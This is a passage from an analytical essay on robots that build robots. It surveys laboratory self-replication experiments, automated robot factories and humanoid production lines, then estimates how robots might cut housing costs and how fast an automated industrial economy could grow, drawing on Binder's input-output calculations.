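In 2024, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnets with solder that the robot melts and lets cool (*Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*). Each joint takes about six minutes. A person hands the robot eight modules one at a time, and connects the new robot to a power supply once the first module is in place. When the first robot can no longer reach the top of the stack, the half-built one bends over to help, as the Cornell tower did. The two robots then built a short beam strong enough to carry one of them. In *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025), one or two robots built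 larger structures, including a bench, but not other robots. They dropped blocks into place and stepped on them until they snapped together.

Lipson, now at Columbia University, has since worked with a different module, a battery-powered bar 28 centimetres long that stretches, shrinks and joins to other bars with magnets at its ends (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024, *Robot Metabolism*). Six loose bars formed a star and a triangle, which joined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it two-thirds faster on a slope. It could also drop a dead bar and replace it with one it found. An operator controlled the bars in every physical experiment, and the folding worked best with a ledge and an obstacle in the right places.

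In the newest result, from October 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Robotic Budding* that two Columbia robots, one of three modules and one of five, each collected enough loose modules to form a copy, which folded into shape and separated from its parent. An operator steered the parents and judged by eye whether each module had docked. Each robot succeeded once, and nobody has yet run the NASA team's "fertility test" of whether a copy can make another copy. The need for steering is a step back from 2005, when the Cornell tower copied itself without it, but the tower took its cubes from fixed points, while the Columbia robots had to reach modules scattered over the floor.

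| Machine | What people supplied | What it made | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes | Finished cubes, power | A four-cube copy in 2.5 minutes | Refilled two feeding points |
| RepRap | Motors, electronics, other bought parts | Plastic parts for another printer | Assembled and maintained it |
| Robot of Smith and colleagues | Finished modules, power | One eight-module copy | Handed over every module and connected the power |
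| Bars of Wyder and colleagues | Bars with batteries | Larger robots, but no copy | Controlled the bars |
| Robots of Zhang and colleagues | Modules with batteries | One three-module copy and one five-module copy | Steered the parents and checked the docking |

### Fanuc's robots

FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer of robots and machine tools, makes many of the parts that laboratory robots receive ready-made. Its *Introduction of Factories* describes machining plants where robots load the machine tools that cut parts for more robots. These plants can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. Other plants cast, press, mould and paint parts. Robots do all the work on servo amplifiers, the units that drive a robot's motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. Finished robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously in automatic tests before an inspection.

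The same account describes workers assembling machine-tool spindles and heavy parts alongside robots. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "fully automated factories" in Packaging World's *Global Automation Leader Fanuc Announces Production of 750,000th Robot*, an article FANUC submitted.

The longest claimed unattended run is 30 days. *Direct input and output system* describes the material-handling method behind FANUC's "720 h" (30-day) system, based on an interview with its inventor. The trade site Industrial Automation India repeats the 30-day figure but adds that people still do the preventive maintenance, programming and supervision. In ordinary practice, unattended runs probably last a night or a weekend. Even 30 days without staff would be impressive only if the machines had also dealt with their own breakdowns.

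FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month around the time it produced its 750,000th, and had capacity for 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics (*FANUC produces 750,000th robot*). More than a quarter of its capacity was therefore idle, which suggests that orders or the supply of bought-in parts limited output more than a shortage of robot labour did.

The federation also reports that "thousands of robots" work in the factories. If that means fewer than 10,000, the factories take less than six weeks to build as many robots as they use. This isn't the factories' doubling time, because a second FANUC would also need machine tools, buildings, presses and furnaces. The company's list of plants includes no steel mill or chip plant.

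### Humanoid robots on the production line

Chinese companies have recently begun to advertise robots that build others of the same shape. UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. The company announced on WeChat that the plant was the first intelligent factory designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year (Kanchwala, 2026, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*).

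The plan is for one robot to leave the line every ten minutes. Making 10,000 robots would then take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a working year. A plant running nonstop would make more than 50,000 a year. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) points out that ten minutes is the time between finished robots, and that each one spends much longer in the factory. Testing alone takes more than four hours, so at full speed at least 24 robots would be under test at once.

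Sales of full-size robots are much lower than capacity. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size. To use a capacity of 10,000 a year, the company would have to sell full-size robots more than five times as fast. According to the Polish article *Fabryka przyszłości już działa*, it had already claimed capacity for over 6,000 at the end of 2025, so capacity exceeded sales before the new plant opened.

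| Company | Claimed capacity | Units made or sold | Who gives the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC (industrial robots) | 11,000 a month | About 8,000 a month made | International Federation of Robotics |
| UBTECH (full-size humanoids) | Over 10,000 a year at Liuzhou | 921 sold in the first half of 2026 | UBTECH, through news reports |
| Leju Robotics (humanoids) | About 10,000 a year | No output figure | Fox News |
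| AgiBot (humanoids) | No capacity figure | 10,000 in total | Fox News |

Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* reports that Leju's line has 24 assembly stages and 77 inspections, and is meant to produce a robot every half hour. All these companies are small compared with the rest of the industry. Chinese factories made more than 635,000 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to official statistics cited by Fronda.pl.

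At Liuzhou, the humanoids mostly move things. According to Gasgoo, they unstack items, stack them on pallets, load them and transport them alongside human staff. Robot arms that can work safely near people, remote-controlled manipulators and rotating workbenches help with the final assembly. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own. Fang Jianxin, a vice-president at the company, told reporters that mass production would be impossible without China's supply chain. Production still begins in other companies' factories, so "robots making robots" describes only its last stage.

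### How well robots cope when something goes wrong

MixNews reports that Figure 02, a humanoid robot made by the American company Figure AI, spent ten months of 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It picked up metal parts and positioned them for welding, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. This is good evidence that it can keep doing one repetitive task for months, but the number of cars doesn't measure how often it dropped a part or needed a technician.

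Robots have begun with the most predictable maintenance jobs. UBTECH says its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, while a second battery keeps it running. This job is predictable because the part to be replaced and its location are known in advance. Replacing a worn gearbox is harder, because the robot must first work out why the arm is shaking, and may then have to remove a screw with a damaged head.

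Wyder and colleagues avoided this difficulty by replacing the whole bar. Modular design makes repair much easier for the robot, but when one component fails, the factory has to make a new 280-gram bar, with motors and electronics. This adds to the manufacturing required unless another machine can repair or recycle the old bar.

Smith and colleagues tested their robot by walking it back and forth along a beam of blocks. Its overall failure rate was 7.1 per cent, mainly because it couldn't detect a failed step. If that is the rate per step, the robot has about a 48 per cent chance of taking ten steps without an error. They suggest adding a switch to the foot to detect whether it has a grip. It is encouraging that the fix is so simple, but it only addresses a fault the designers already know about.

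Handling unplanned faults depends much more on the software. Fox News calls software the main remaining problem for humanoids, because objects, lighting and tasks vary more in homes and warehouses than on a production line. A breakdown makes even a tidy factory unpredictable, for example when a torn bag spills screws under a conveyor.

### Why recovering from faults matters more than speed

The table gives the average output of a machine that runs unattended through a 16-hour night and stops at the first fault, assuming that every part has the same small chance of a fault.

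| Time per part | Parts made if one in 1,000 causes a fault | Parts made if one in 10,000 causes a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 944 | 2,502 |
| 10 seconds | 997 | 4,379 |

Doubling the speed of the less reliable machine adds less than 6 per cent to its output, because the machine reaches its first fault sooner and then stands still until morning. Extra speed raises output much more when faults are rare. Making the slower machine ten times as reliable multiplies its output by more than two and a half.

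In a self-replicating factory without people, nobody arrives in the morning. Let n be the number of operations needed to make one copy of a machine, f the chance that an operation causes a fault, and q the share of faults that the machines can clear themselves. An uncleared fault puts a machine out of action for good. If making a copy takes a time T, the number of machines grows at the rate

(1 − n × f × (1 − q))/T

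Working faster shortens T, which multiplies the growth rate but can't turn a negative rate into a positive one. If a copy takes 10,000 operations and one in 1,000 goes wrong, there are ten faults per copy. The machines must clear nine of those ten to keep their number steady. If they clear 95 per cent of faults, their number grows at half the rate of machines that never fail, and if they clear 99 per cent, it grows at nine-tenths of that rate. If they clear only 80 per cent, the population shrinks, and working faster makes it shrink faster.

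People can clear the remaining faults, as they do in real factories, but q would then have to keep rising as the machines multiply.

A trial that reports only success on one task gives f for that task but not q. For self-replication, researchers would also need to record whether the robot notices a failure, whether it recovers, and whether it leaves the machine in a state that causes another fault later.

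### From supplied parts to ore

Every module in the MIT and Columbia robots contains a motor and electronics. To make the motor, a factory needs copper wire, insulation, magnets, bearings and accurately cut gears. To make the copper wire, it needs a smelter and a machine that draws metal into wire, both of which also contain motors. The laboratory robots start with finished modules. FANUC starts earlier, with cast and machined parts, but people help keep its plants running, and other firms supply the materials.

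The NASA team's third stage, in which the machines receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, would be a good target for the next demonstration. A group could fence off a set of robots and machine tools, supply it with metal and plastic, and publish a list of everything else that crossed the fence, with its mass and price. The robots and tools would have to build a complete second set. The researchers would then remove the original machines and have the second set build a third, because the effects of worn tools and small measurement errors might not show up in the first copy.

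The group would also have to log every minute of human help, including remote control, and show that the help per copy falls from one generation to the next. Outsiders could introduce faults the designers had not tested, such as a blunt cutter or a bearing of the wrong size. A slow system that recovered from most of these faults would be better evidence for the scenario than a fast one that needed a technician every day.

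Starting from ore would be a separate and larger test, since even the Autofac's designer expects a steel mill to be worthwhile only if it supplies thousands of his machines. The first stage could be a mine and a mill that run and repair themselves with bought spare parts. The whole system would sustain itself only when the factory they supplied could make those parts, including the electronics that control the furnace.

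## What buildings cost and how much robots could remove

A construction robot can make buildings cheaper without copying itself, by doing work that builders now pay for. The most it can save depends on what makes up the cost of a building. The best figures are for houses. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), an American trade association, surveys its members every few years about the price of a typical new house. *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) reports an average price of $665,298, of which construction accounted for 64.4 per cent and the plot 13.7 per cent.

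The survey doesn't separate labour from materials. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) puts each at about half of construction costs. The blog post *(Lack of) Economies of Scale in Home Building* (2026) puts labour and materials together at 97 per cent of costs, leaving about 3 per cent for equipment. Applying these shares to the physical work gives the following split.

| Part of the price | Thousand dollars | Share |
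|---|---|---|
| Plot, with roads and drains | 91 | 13.7% |
| Site labour | 195 | 29.3% |
| Materials | 195 | 29.3% |
| Equipment | 12 | 1.8% |
| Permits and fees | 20 | 3.0% |
| Architects and engineers | 6 | 1.0% |
| Finance | 10 | 1.5% |
| Overheads | 38 | 5.7% |
| Marketing and sales commission | 25 | 3.7% |
| Builder's profit | 73 | 11.0% |
| Total | 665 | 100% |

These figures are rough. Only 41 builders gave usable answers, and a firm that builds a few expensive houses counts as much as one that builds thousands, so the survey's average price is about $150,000 above the official one. The plot's share of the price was also unusually low, compared with an average of 20.4 per cent between 2002 and 2024 (Lynch, *Government Regulation in the Price of a New Home*, 2026). Materials have become more expensive since the survey. NAHB's *Cost of Materials Rises, Especially for Smaller Builders*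 (2026) reports a 6.7 per cent rise in the year to July 2026, which would add about $13,000 to the cost of this house.

"Site labour" covers more than wages. Potter cites estimates that 100 square feet of house take about 86.5 hours of work, so the surveyed 2,647-square-foot house would take about 2,290 hours. The $195,000 for site labour therefore works out to about $85 an hour, far more than most building workers earn. The difference presumably covers subcontractors' insurance, vans, offices and profits.

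### Three steps towards free construction

Suppose robots first do all the site work for free, then also replace the workers who make the materials. Finally, the materials and equipment become so cheap that their cost can be ignored. The table compares the surveyed house with an identical one on a plot costing $600,000, an invented figure for an expensive city. All other costs stay the same in dollars.

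| | Plot at $91,000 | Plot at $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price today | $665,000 | $1,174,000 |
| Site labour free | $471,000 (−29%) | $980,000 (−17%) |
| Labour in making materials also free | $415,000 (−38%) | $924,000 (−21%) |
| Materials and equipment also free | $264,000 (−60%) | $773,000 (−34%) |

The middle step uses labour's share in the American wood-products industry, which was 28.6 per cent in 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wood Products* (2025). Labour's share will differ for other materials, and the figure leaves out the wages of loggers, lorry drivers and the people who make saws. If wages make up two-thirds of the price of materials once these suppliers are included, as they do of income in general, this step saves $130,000 instead of $56,000.

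Most of the work that goes into a house happens away from the building site. *National Impact of Home Building and Remodeling* (Emrath, 2020) uses national input-output tables to estimate that an average new house requires 2.90 years of full-time work across all industries, from sawmills to estate agents. The 2,290 hours on site are a little over one year of that. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, who are common in building, so the true total is higher and site work is probably less than two-fifths of it. Robots that worked only on building sites would therefore not replace most of the labour.

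Even the last row of the table may be too pessimistic. Builders who tie up less money in each house can accept less profit on it, and competition would push them to. If finance, overheads, selling costs and profit kept their present share of the price, the first house would sell for $151,000 and the second for $716,000. Robots could also lay the roads and drains that account for part of a plot's cost. Emrath uses an official figure of 10.6 per cent of the price for raw land, about half the long-run share of a finished plot.

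However, land prices could rise if buyers use the savings to outbid each other for plots, as Freitas suggested. In a city that permits only a fixed number of new homes, landowners would then receive the savings, and home prices would hardly change.

*Building Costs and House Prices* (Potter and Syverson, 2025) provides some evidence that construction costs affect house prices less than people might expect. It compares growth in the two across as many as 178 American cities. Since 2000, differences in building costs have explained less than 10 per cent of the differences in price growth. Nationally, prices have outgrown building costs by more than 60 per cent since 1975. The gap is widest in places such as San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, which have a reputation for building too little, and much smaller in Houston and Dallas, which build a lot.

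This is good evidence that something other than construction costs drives prices in expensive cities. It is a poor guide to what nearly free construction would do, because building costs in most cities grew at rates within about a percentage point of each other, and the data include nothing like a 90 per cent fall. In a city like Houston, where builders can usually find another plot, buyers would probably get most of the savings from such a fall.

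### Sixty years without progress

Earlier machines raised productivity much less in construction than in other industries. Potter reports estimates that between 1947 and 2010 the value produced per hour of work rose 16-fold in American agriculture and nearly ninefold in manufacturing, but by about 10 per cent in construction. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that construction productivity rose until the 1960s and has fallen since.

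The fall in productivity is less certain than the stagnation. To compare output over time, economists have to remove the effect of rising prices, and Goolsbee and Syverson acknowledge that much of the decline they found comes from an official price index that rose faster than the others. Another study counted homes per worker, but that measure misses the growth of new American houses from about 1,500 to over 2,500 square feet, as well as renovation, which now accounts for nearly half of residential construction spending.

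Counting hours of work avoids some of these difficulties. A government study found that 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of work to build in 1962 and 82 in 1969, compared with about 86.5 today. A modern house is better insulated and has more bathrooms, so builders get somewhat more done in an hour than they did then. Still, hardly any other large industry has raised its productivity so little in sixty years of new tools.

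According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025), output per hour in 2024 rose by 6.1 per cent in single-family housing and fell by 12.8 per cent in apartment construction. In highway, street and bridge construction, it fell every year from 2021 to 2024. These figures leave out subcontractors' hours, and productivity growth is usually lower when the bureau's economists include them.

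### Which causes robots would remove

Potter's main explanation is that improving one part of building tends to add costs in another. Factory-made houses are the clearest case. A factory can use specialised machines and repeat the same steps, but it has to split the house into pieces small enough for a lorry, strengthen them for the journey and join them on site. It can also sell only within about a day's drive. *(Lack of) Economies of Scale in Home Building* summarises Potter's research as finding almost no savings from scale, even for manufactured homes.

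Mobile robots could avoid this trade-off by bringing the machinery to the site. They would also help with small production runs. Americans buy about 15 million cars a year but build only about a million single-family houses, so a machine that makes one kind of wall panel may never pay for itself. A general-purpose robot can frame a house one week and a warehouse the next.

Variation between sites is harder to handle. Slopes, soils, winds and earthquake risks differ, and the United States has about 20,000 authorities that issue building permits. A robot that can follow any drawings would cope with a new floor plan, but it would also have to detect when the ground is softer than the designer assumed. Potter adds that drawings for houses are often sparse, and that tradespeople fill the gaps from custom and experience. Robots would need either that knowledge or more complete drawings, which would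 raise the cost of design.

Cheap materials have also held back change. Builders would like to replace drywall, the plasterboard that lines most American rooms, because it takes a long time to install, but every alternative costs much more. Free robot labour would make slow installation irrelevant, but it would do little to lower the price of the board, which highly efficient factories already make.

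A shortage of skilled workers seems to be a smaller obstacle. NAHB's *HBI Report Reveals Economic Impact of Labor Shortages on Housing Production* (2025) estimates that the shortage costs the industry $10.8 billion a year, mostly because 19,000 houses go unbuilt. Those houses are about 2 per cent of the number Americans build in a year. Robots would therefore do much more for housing by lowering its cost than by filling vacancies.

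### Printed walls and robots for a single trade

A house printer builds walls by moving a nozzle around the floor plan and laying down concrete in layers. In the NAHB survey, the frame, sheathing, outer finish, insulation and drywall cost $102,000, or 15 per cent of the price of the house. A printer that replaced them all for free would save that much at most. The real limit is lower, because the concrete isn't free and the survey's figure for framing includes the roof, which the printer doesn't build.

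People would still have to install the plumbing, wiring, heating and cooling, which would cost $82,000 before any taps or lights. They would also have to dig the foundations and fit the kitchen and floors. So a low price or short build time for the walls alone is weak evidence that the whole house would be cheap.

Robots for other single trades could save less. Drywall accounts for 2.1 per cent of the price and painting for 1.7 per cent. If labour is half of each, a robot that did both jobs for free would save less than 2 per cent. Finishing sooner would also save little. Builders spend $10,220 per house on finance, so even halving that would save less than 1 per cent.

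The savings become large only when robots take over nearly every trade, which may explain why earlier inventions made so little difference. Potter notes that building costs rose faster than other prices even as builders adopted drywall (in place of slower plaster), power tools, factory-made roof trusses and ready-made windows. Each invention improved only a few of the many tasks in building. A robot that could do all of them would save much more, but it would have to be far more capable than a printer.

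### Permission to build

Building houses faster would not remove the need for permission to build them. Lynch surveyed 54 land developers and 337 builders about regulation and estimates that it accounts for 26.4 per cent of the price of a new house, or $131,734 out of $499,500. This overlaps with the costs of land, labour and materials, so it can't be added to them. The figures come from firms that would like fewer rules and from a trade association that campaigns on their behalf, although Lynch doesn't claim that all the rules are excessive.

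Robots could remove much of this cost, because many rules require extra materials or work. Changes to building codes over the past ten years are the largest item, at $40,288. Together with design standards and labour-safety rules, they come to $76,000. Most of that would fall as construction became cheaper, and safety rules for workers would add no cost on a site with no workers. Robots would do little to reduce the other $56,000, which is mainly fees, zoning applications, required studies and land that developers have to give up or leave empty.

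Lynch estimates that the delay itself adds only 0.8 per cent to the price, although developers who reported delays put them at about seven months on average, and builders at a little over six weeks. Delay would matter much more in a fast-growing economy. If owners could earn 60 per cent a year elsewhere, a seven-month delay would cost them about 32 per cent of the money tied up.

Rules can also prevent an improvement from spreading. Potter reports that provisions for tall buildings with heavy timber frames took over a decade to enter the model building code, and some American states still use versions from 2012 and 2015. Plumbers' unions have lobbied against plastic pipes that are easier for people who aren't plumbers to install. Robots that threatened every building trade at once would probably face at least as much resistance.

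The best reply is that robots could start with the factories, mines and power plants they need to multiply, rather than with city housing. An owner can put many of these on cheap, flat land far from neighbours. One site can hold dozens of identical buildings, which removes much of the variation that makes houses hard to standardise. Land would then be a smaller share of the cost, as it is in the first column of the table, and fewer people would have a reason to object.

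Official productivity figures partly support this reply. Output per hour in industrial building rose by 45.7 per cent in 2023 and 16.0 per cent in 2024, or 69 per cent in two years, while housing and roads did much worse. But the bureau leaves out subcontractors' hours. In 2023 output rose by nearly half while counted hours rose by only 2.6 per cent, so subcontractors may have done much of the extra work. The figures show at least that Americans can still expand industrial building quickly.

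Remote projects have their own obstacles. A mine or power plant may need an environmental study before digging starts, and it needs roads and power lines that cross other people's land. Potter mentions a British high-speed railway whose builders had to put up a very expensive shield to protect bats. Robots could have built the shield for much less, but they would still have had to wait for approval.

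## How fast today's industry could reproduce itself

Unpaid robots make a factory cheaper, but other factories still have to make its steel, concrete and machinery. A group of industries can grow only as fast as they can supply each other. John von Neumann, who also described the universal constructor, worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which they can grow, called the von Neumann growth rate.

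### Two industries that build each other

Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. Each machine takes 0.3 units of energy to make, and the energy industry uses a tenth of its own output. Producing one unit of energy a year takes 2 machines, and producing one machine a year takes half a machine.

An economy with seven machines grows fastest when four produce energy and three make machines. The four produce 2 units of energy a year, of which the energy industry uses 0.2. The remaining 1.8 units are just enough to make six machines, which is also the most the other three machines can make in a year. The economy therefore adds machines at a rate of six a year, which is a growth rate of 6/7, or 86 per cent a year. If new machines start work at once, the economy doubles in about ten months.

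A single capital-intensive industry slows the growth of every industry that depends on it. Suppose each unit of energy needs 4 machines instead of 2. Making six machines a year then takes eight machines in the energy industry and three in the machinery industry, so the growth rate falls to 6/11, or 55 per cent. Almost three-quarters of all machines would be in the energy industry. Growth could not exceed 6/8, or 75 per cent, even if the machinery industry needed no machines.

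Wear lowers both rates further. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, they would fall to 76 and 45 per cent.

### The same calculation for 398 industries

Binder makes this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, whose first part he revised in May 2026. He combines the official input-output tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, with figures for the buildings and equipment that industries hold and how fast these wear out. Adding public roads, water systems and power plants raises the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He assumes that production methods stay the same but that no industry pays wages.

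In Binder's model, the outputs of all industries have to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs and g is the growth rate. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the replacements for its worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. In the two-industry example, A contains the 0.3 and the 0.1, B contains the 2 and the 0.5, and g is 0.86. The principle is the same with 398 industries, but finding g takes a computer.

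If factories run for the same hours as now, g is 0.61 a year. Output then doubles in 14 months and, because growth compounds, grows by 84 per cent over a year. Many factories stand idle at night and at weekends, so Binder also uses a government survey of how much they could produce in an emergency, working round the clock with stops for maintenance. This raises g to 0.85. With no stops it would be 1.38, which he treats as a theoretical maximum. He expects g for robot factories to be between 0.85 and 1.38.

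In the economy that grows this fast, construction makes up 19.5 per cent of output, up from 4.7 per cent today, and machinery makes up 17.1 per cent, up from 1.1 per cent.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries. The rates for Britain and Ireland are suspiciously high because of problems with their data. Among the others, the rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of American accounts. It is weaker evidence that the method is sound, since all the countries use similar machines and Binder treats their accounts in much the same way.

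### Robots, delays and saving

Binder starts by assuming free labour, then adds costs one at a time. The table shows his growth rate after each addition, so each row includes the costs above it.

| | Rate, plant used as now | Doubling time | Rate, emergency use of plant | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.79 | 11 months |
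| Dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 16 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Saving only part of output | 0.23 | 3 years | 0.32 | 26 months |

For the second row, Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four people because it runs almost nonstop. The robots' computing happens in data centres, where an eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a million billion operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, one server can replace about 130 workers.

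Robots and computing then slow growth very little. But if both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls to 0.33 with present use of plant and 0.46 with emergency use. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but his table shows a fall of about 40 per cent. The increase may also be more than tenfold, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain covers four orders of magnitude.

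The third row doubles the capital that mining and fuel production need, to allow for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels.

Delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose there is only one kind of capital, each unit produces *a* new units a year, and each new unit starts work after a delay of τ years. The units that start work today come from the smaller economy of τ years ago, so the growth rate is

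g = a × e^(−gτ)

| Delay | Growth rate if a = 0.8 | Growth rate if a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Without a delay, doubling the productivity of capital doubles the growth rate. With a two-year delay, it raises growth by less than half.

Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The average delay for a building is about half its construction time, because materials installed at the start sit unused until the building is finished, while those installed at the end are in use almost immediately. Six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months, so the table is a little pessimistic by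 his own estimate.

Much longer delays would slow growth without stopping it. If buildings were delayed by two years on average and equipment by about five weeks, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.48, before accounting for more expensive mining. The economy would still double in 17 months.

The last row is a matter of choice as well as engineering. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much a planner would save:

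growth rate = (g − ρ)/η

ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. His results match a ρ of 10 per cent and an η of 1.5. With these values, people reinvest a little over half of output.

If factories and equipment were used as heavily as they are now, the economy would grow by 26 per cent a year, just below the usual 30 per cent benchmark for explosive growth. With emergency use, growth would reach 38 per cent, so whether it counts as explosive depends partly on whether factories run at night. Even at 26 per cent, the economy would double about five times as fast as world output has during the industrial era.

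Binder gives a more optimistic figure in his later article, where an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That implies a growth rate of about 0.83 a year if all output were reinvested, close to the rate before accounting for more expensive mining and delays. Including them lowers the rate to 0.59, so an economy that reinvests half its output would double in about 28 months.

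Binder's calculation also assumes more automation than the minimal route does, because it assumes that managers, engineers and accountants are replaced as well as factory workers. The result therefore shows what physical capital could do if no kind of labour were scarce.

### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy makes plenty of meals and haircuts but very few of the machines that make machines, so it could not grow at these rates immediately. A simple model shows how long the change might take. Suppose investors divert a fraction f of present output each year into a new, fully automated industry that also reinvests everything it makes. If capital is worth k years of output, the new industry is as large as the whole old economy after

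t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × k/f)

years. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, diverting 13 per cent of output takes four and a half years. This is about what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing, so it would need nearly all their physical investment. Diverting only 0.1 per cent takes twelve and a half years. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by just eight years, because the new industry soon pays for most of its own growth.

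Binder also modelled the change across 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides each year what to build, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because so little of the present economy makes them. Electricity grows much more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size because every other industry uses energy.

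| Assumptions | Electricity doubles after | Doubles again after |
|---|---|---|
| Plant used as now, no delays | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Emergency use of plant, no delays | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Emergency use, half-year delays, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

Most of Binder's plausible combinations of assumptions put the first doubling four to five years after the start of full automation. With delays of a year and only 30 per cent of output reinvested, it comes after nearly seven years. Converting old buildings and scrapping unneeded machinery would save a few months at most, partly because most existing capital is in things like houses and shops that people still use.

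Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers in the early years, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. A city that ordered a bridge during those years could pay more than it would today. Bridges would become as cheap as in the scenario only after the stock of machines had grown.

### Old recipes and new ones

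Binder's first calculation assumes today's production methods, which suit expensive workers and cheap capital. In a robot economy, labor would be cheap and capital expensive, so he also estimated the effect of changing these methods without inventing new ones. Factories would no longer need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could copy the best-run plants, replace durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use more robots in place of other machinery.

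Removing everything that exists only for human workers is the safest of these changes. It raises the emergency rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, with faster building than in the first calculation. The other changes bring it to 1.28, but some of the evidence for them is weak. For the most ambitious version of cheaper equipment, the AI model Claude supplied the engineering limits for each kind of capital, without measured data to support them.

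Older American tables support the same conclusion. The free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because industry has replaced workers with machines. If robots supplied labour cheaply, a steelworks with simple equipment and fifty workers, once expensive to staff, could be a better choice than a modern one. Binder used his model to select the best method for each of 97 comparable goods from those in use in five years between 1947 and 2017. Combining old methods with the other changes, he estimates a likely growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

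Such estimates suggest that current methods don't set the limit on how fast industry could reproduce itself. They are less certain than the first calculation, because the old tables describe somewhat different products. The individual methods, such as the 1947 recipe for steel, were used in real plants, but nobody has run a robot economy that combines methods from five different years. Binder also did not recalculate how poorer ores would affect the new mixture of methods.

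In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks beyond existing technology to an energy system designed to copy itself rapidly. He finds that solar equipment built to last one year might double in a few weeks, though some of the technology is not yet in large-scale use. A whole economy would not necessarily double that fast. With current technology and free energy, the growth rate he calculates rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools then limit it. He thinks robots and chips might limit growth even more, as they have longer supply chains than energy or metals.

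### Two cruder estimates

Other writers have estimated similar speeds in much less detail. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with current physical technology and abundant AI, robots could double their number in something like a year, rather than a month or a decade. They say the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. They describe their work as a rough research note and are less confident than usual in its methods.

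One of their methods compares the value that production adds each year with the capital it needs. As an invented example, a group of factories might add $2 billion of value a year using $3 billion of plant. If all the added value could become new plant, the group's capital would grow at a rate of two-thirds a year and double in about 12 months. This calculation applies the AK model from growth theory. It is easy to do, but it assumes that every dollar of output could become any machine. That assumption fails in the two-industry example, because extra machinery is useless without the energy to run it.

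The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that works all 8,760 hours of the year at $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work. A $30,000 robot therefore pays for itself in six weeks, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* also calculates. A $100,000 robot takes about 20 weeks. If the $30,000 robot works only 2,000 hours a year, as a human employee does, it takes six months.

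In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also use robot earnings to derive the doubling time of about six months for full reinvestment. Such estimates show why owners would want robots much better than they show how fast robots could multiply. The calculation values the robot's work at a human wage, which could fall steeply once robots were common. The robot's earnings also have to buy another robot from a factory that needs machine tools, metals and electricity, which take longer to expand. Binder uses the six-week payback only to argue that labour would be cheap, and estimates the growth rate from the input-output tables.

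Binder writes that a server would pay for itself in about a week, but a $425,000 server that replaces 130 workers, each earning $70,000 a year, would take about two and a half weeks. The error has little effect on growth.

Davidson and Hadshar also consider how doubling times might change. Manufacturers usually get cheaper and faster with practice, and a learning curve describes this as a constant percentage saving each time total production doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The sixth takes about four months, and the eleventh about five weeks. All the doublings together, however many there are, would fit into

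12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months

so the model blows up after five years, which is no more a forecast than the blow-ups in growth theory. Learning could still make a large difference to the first few doublings. With five of them, the total falls from 60 months to about 40.

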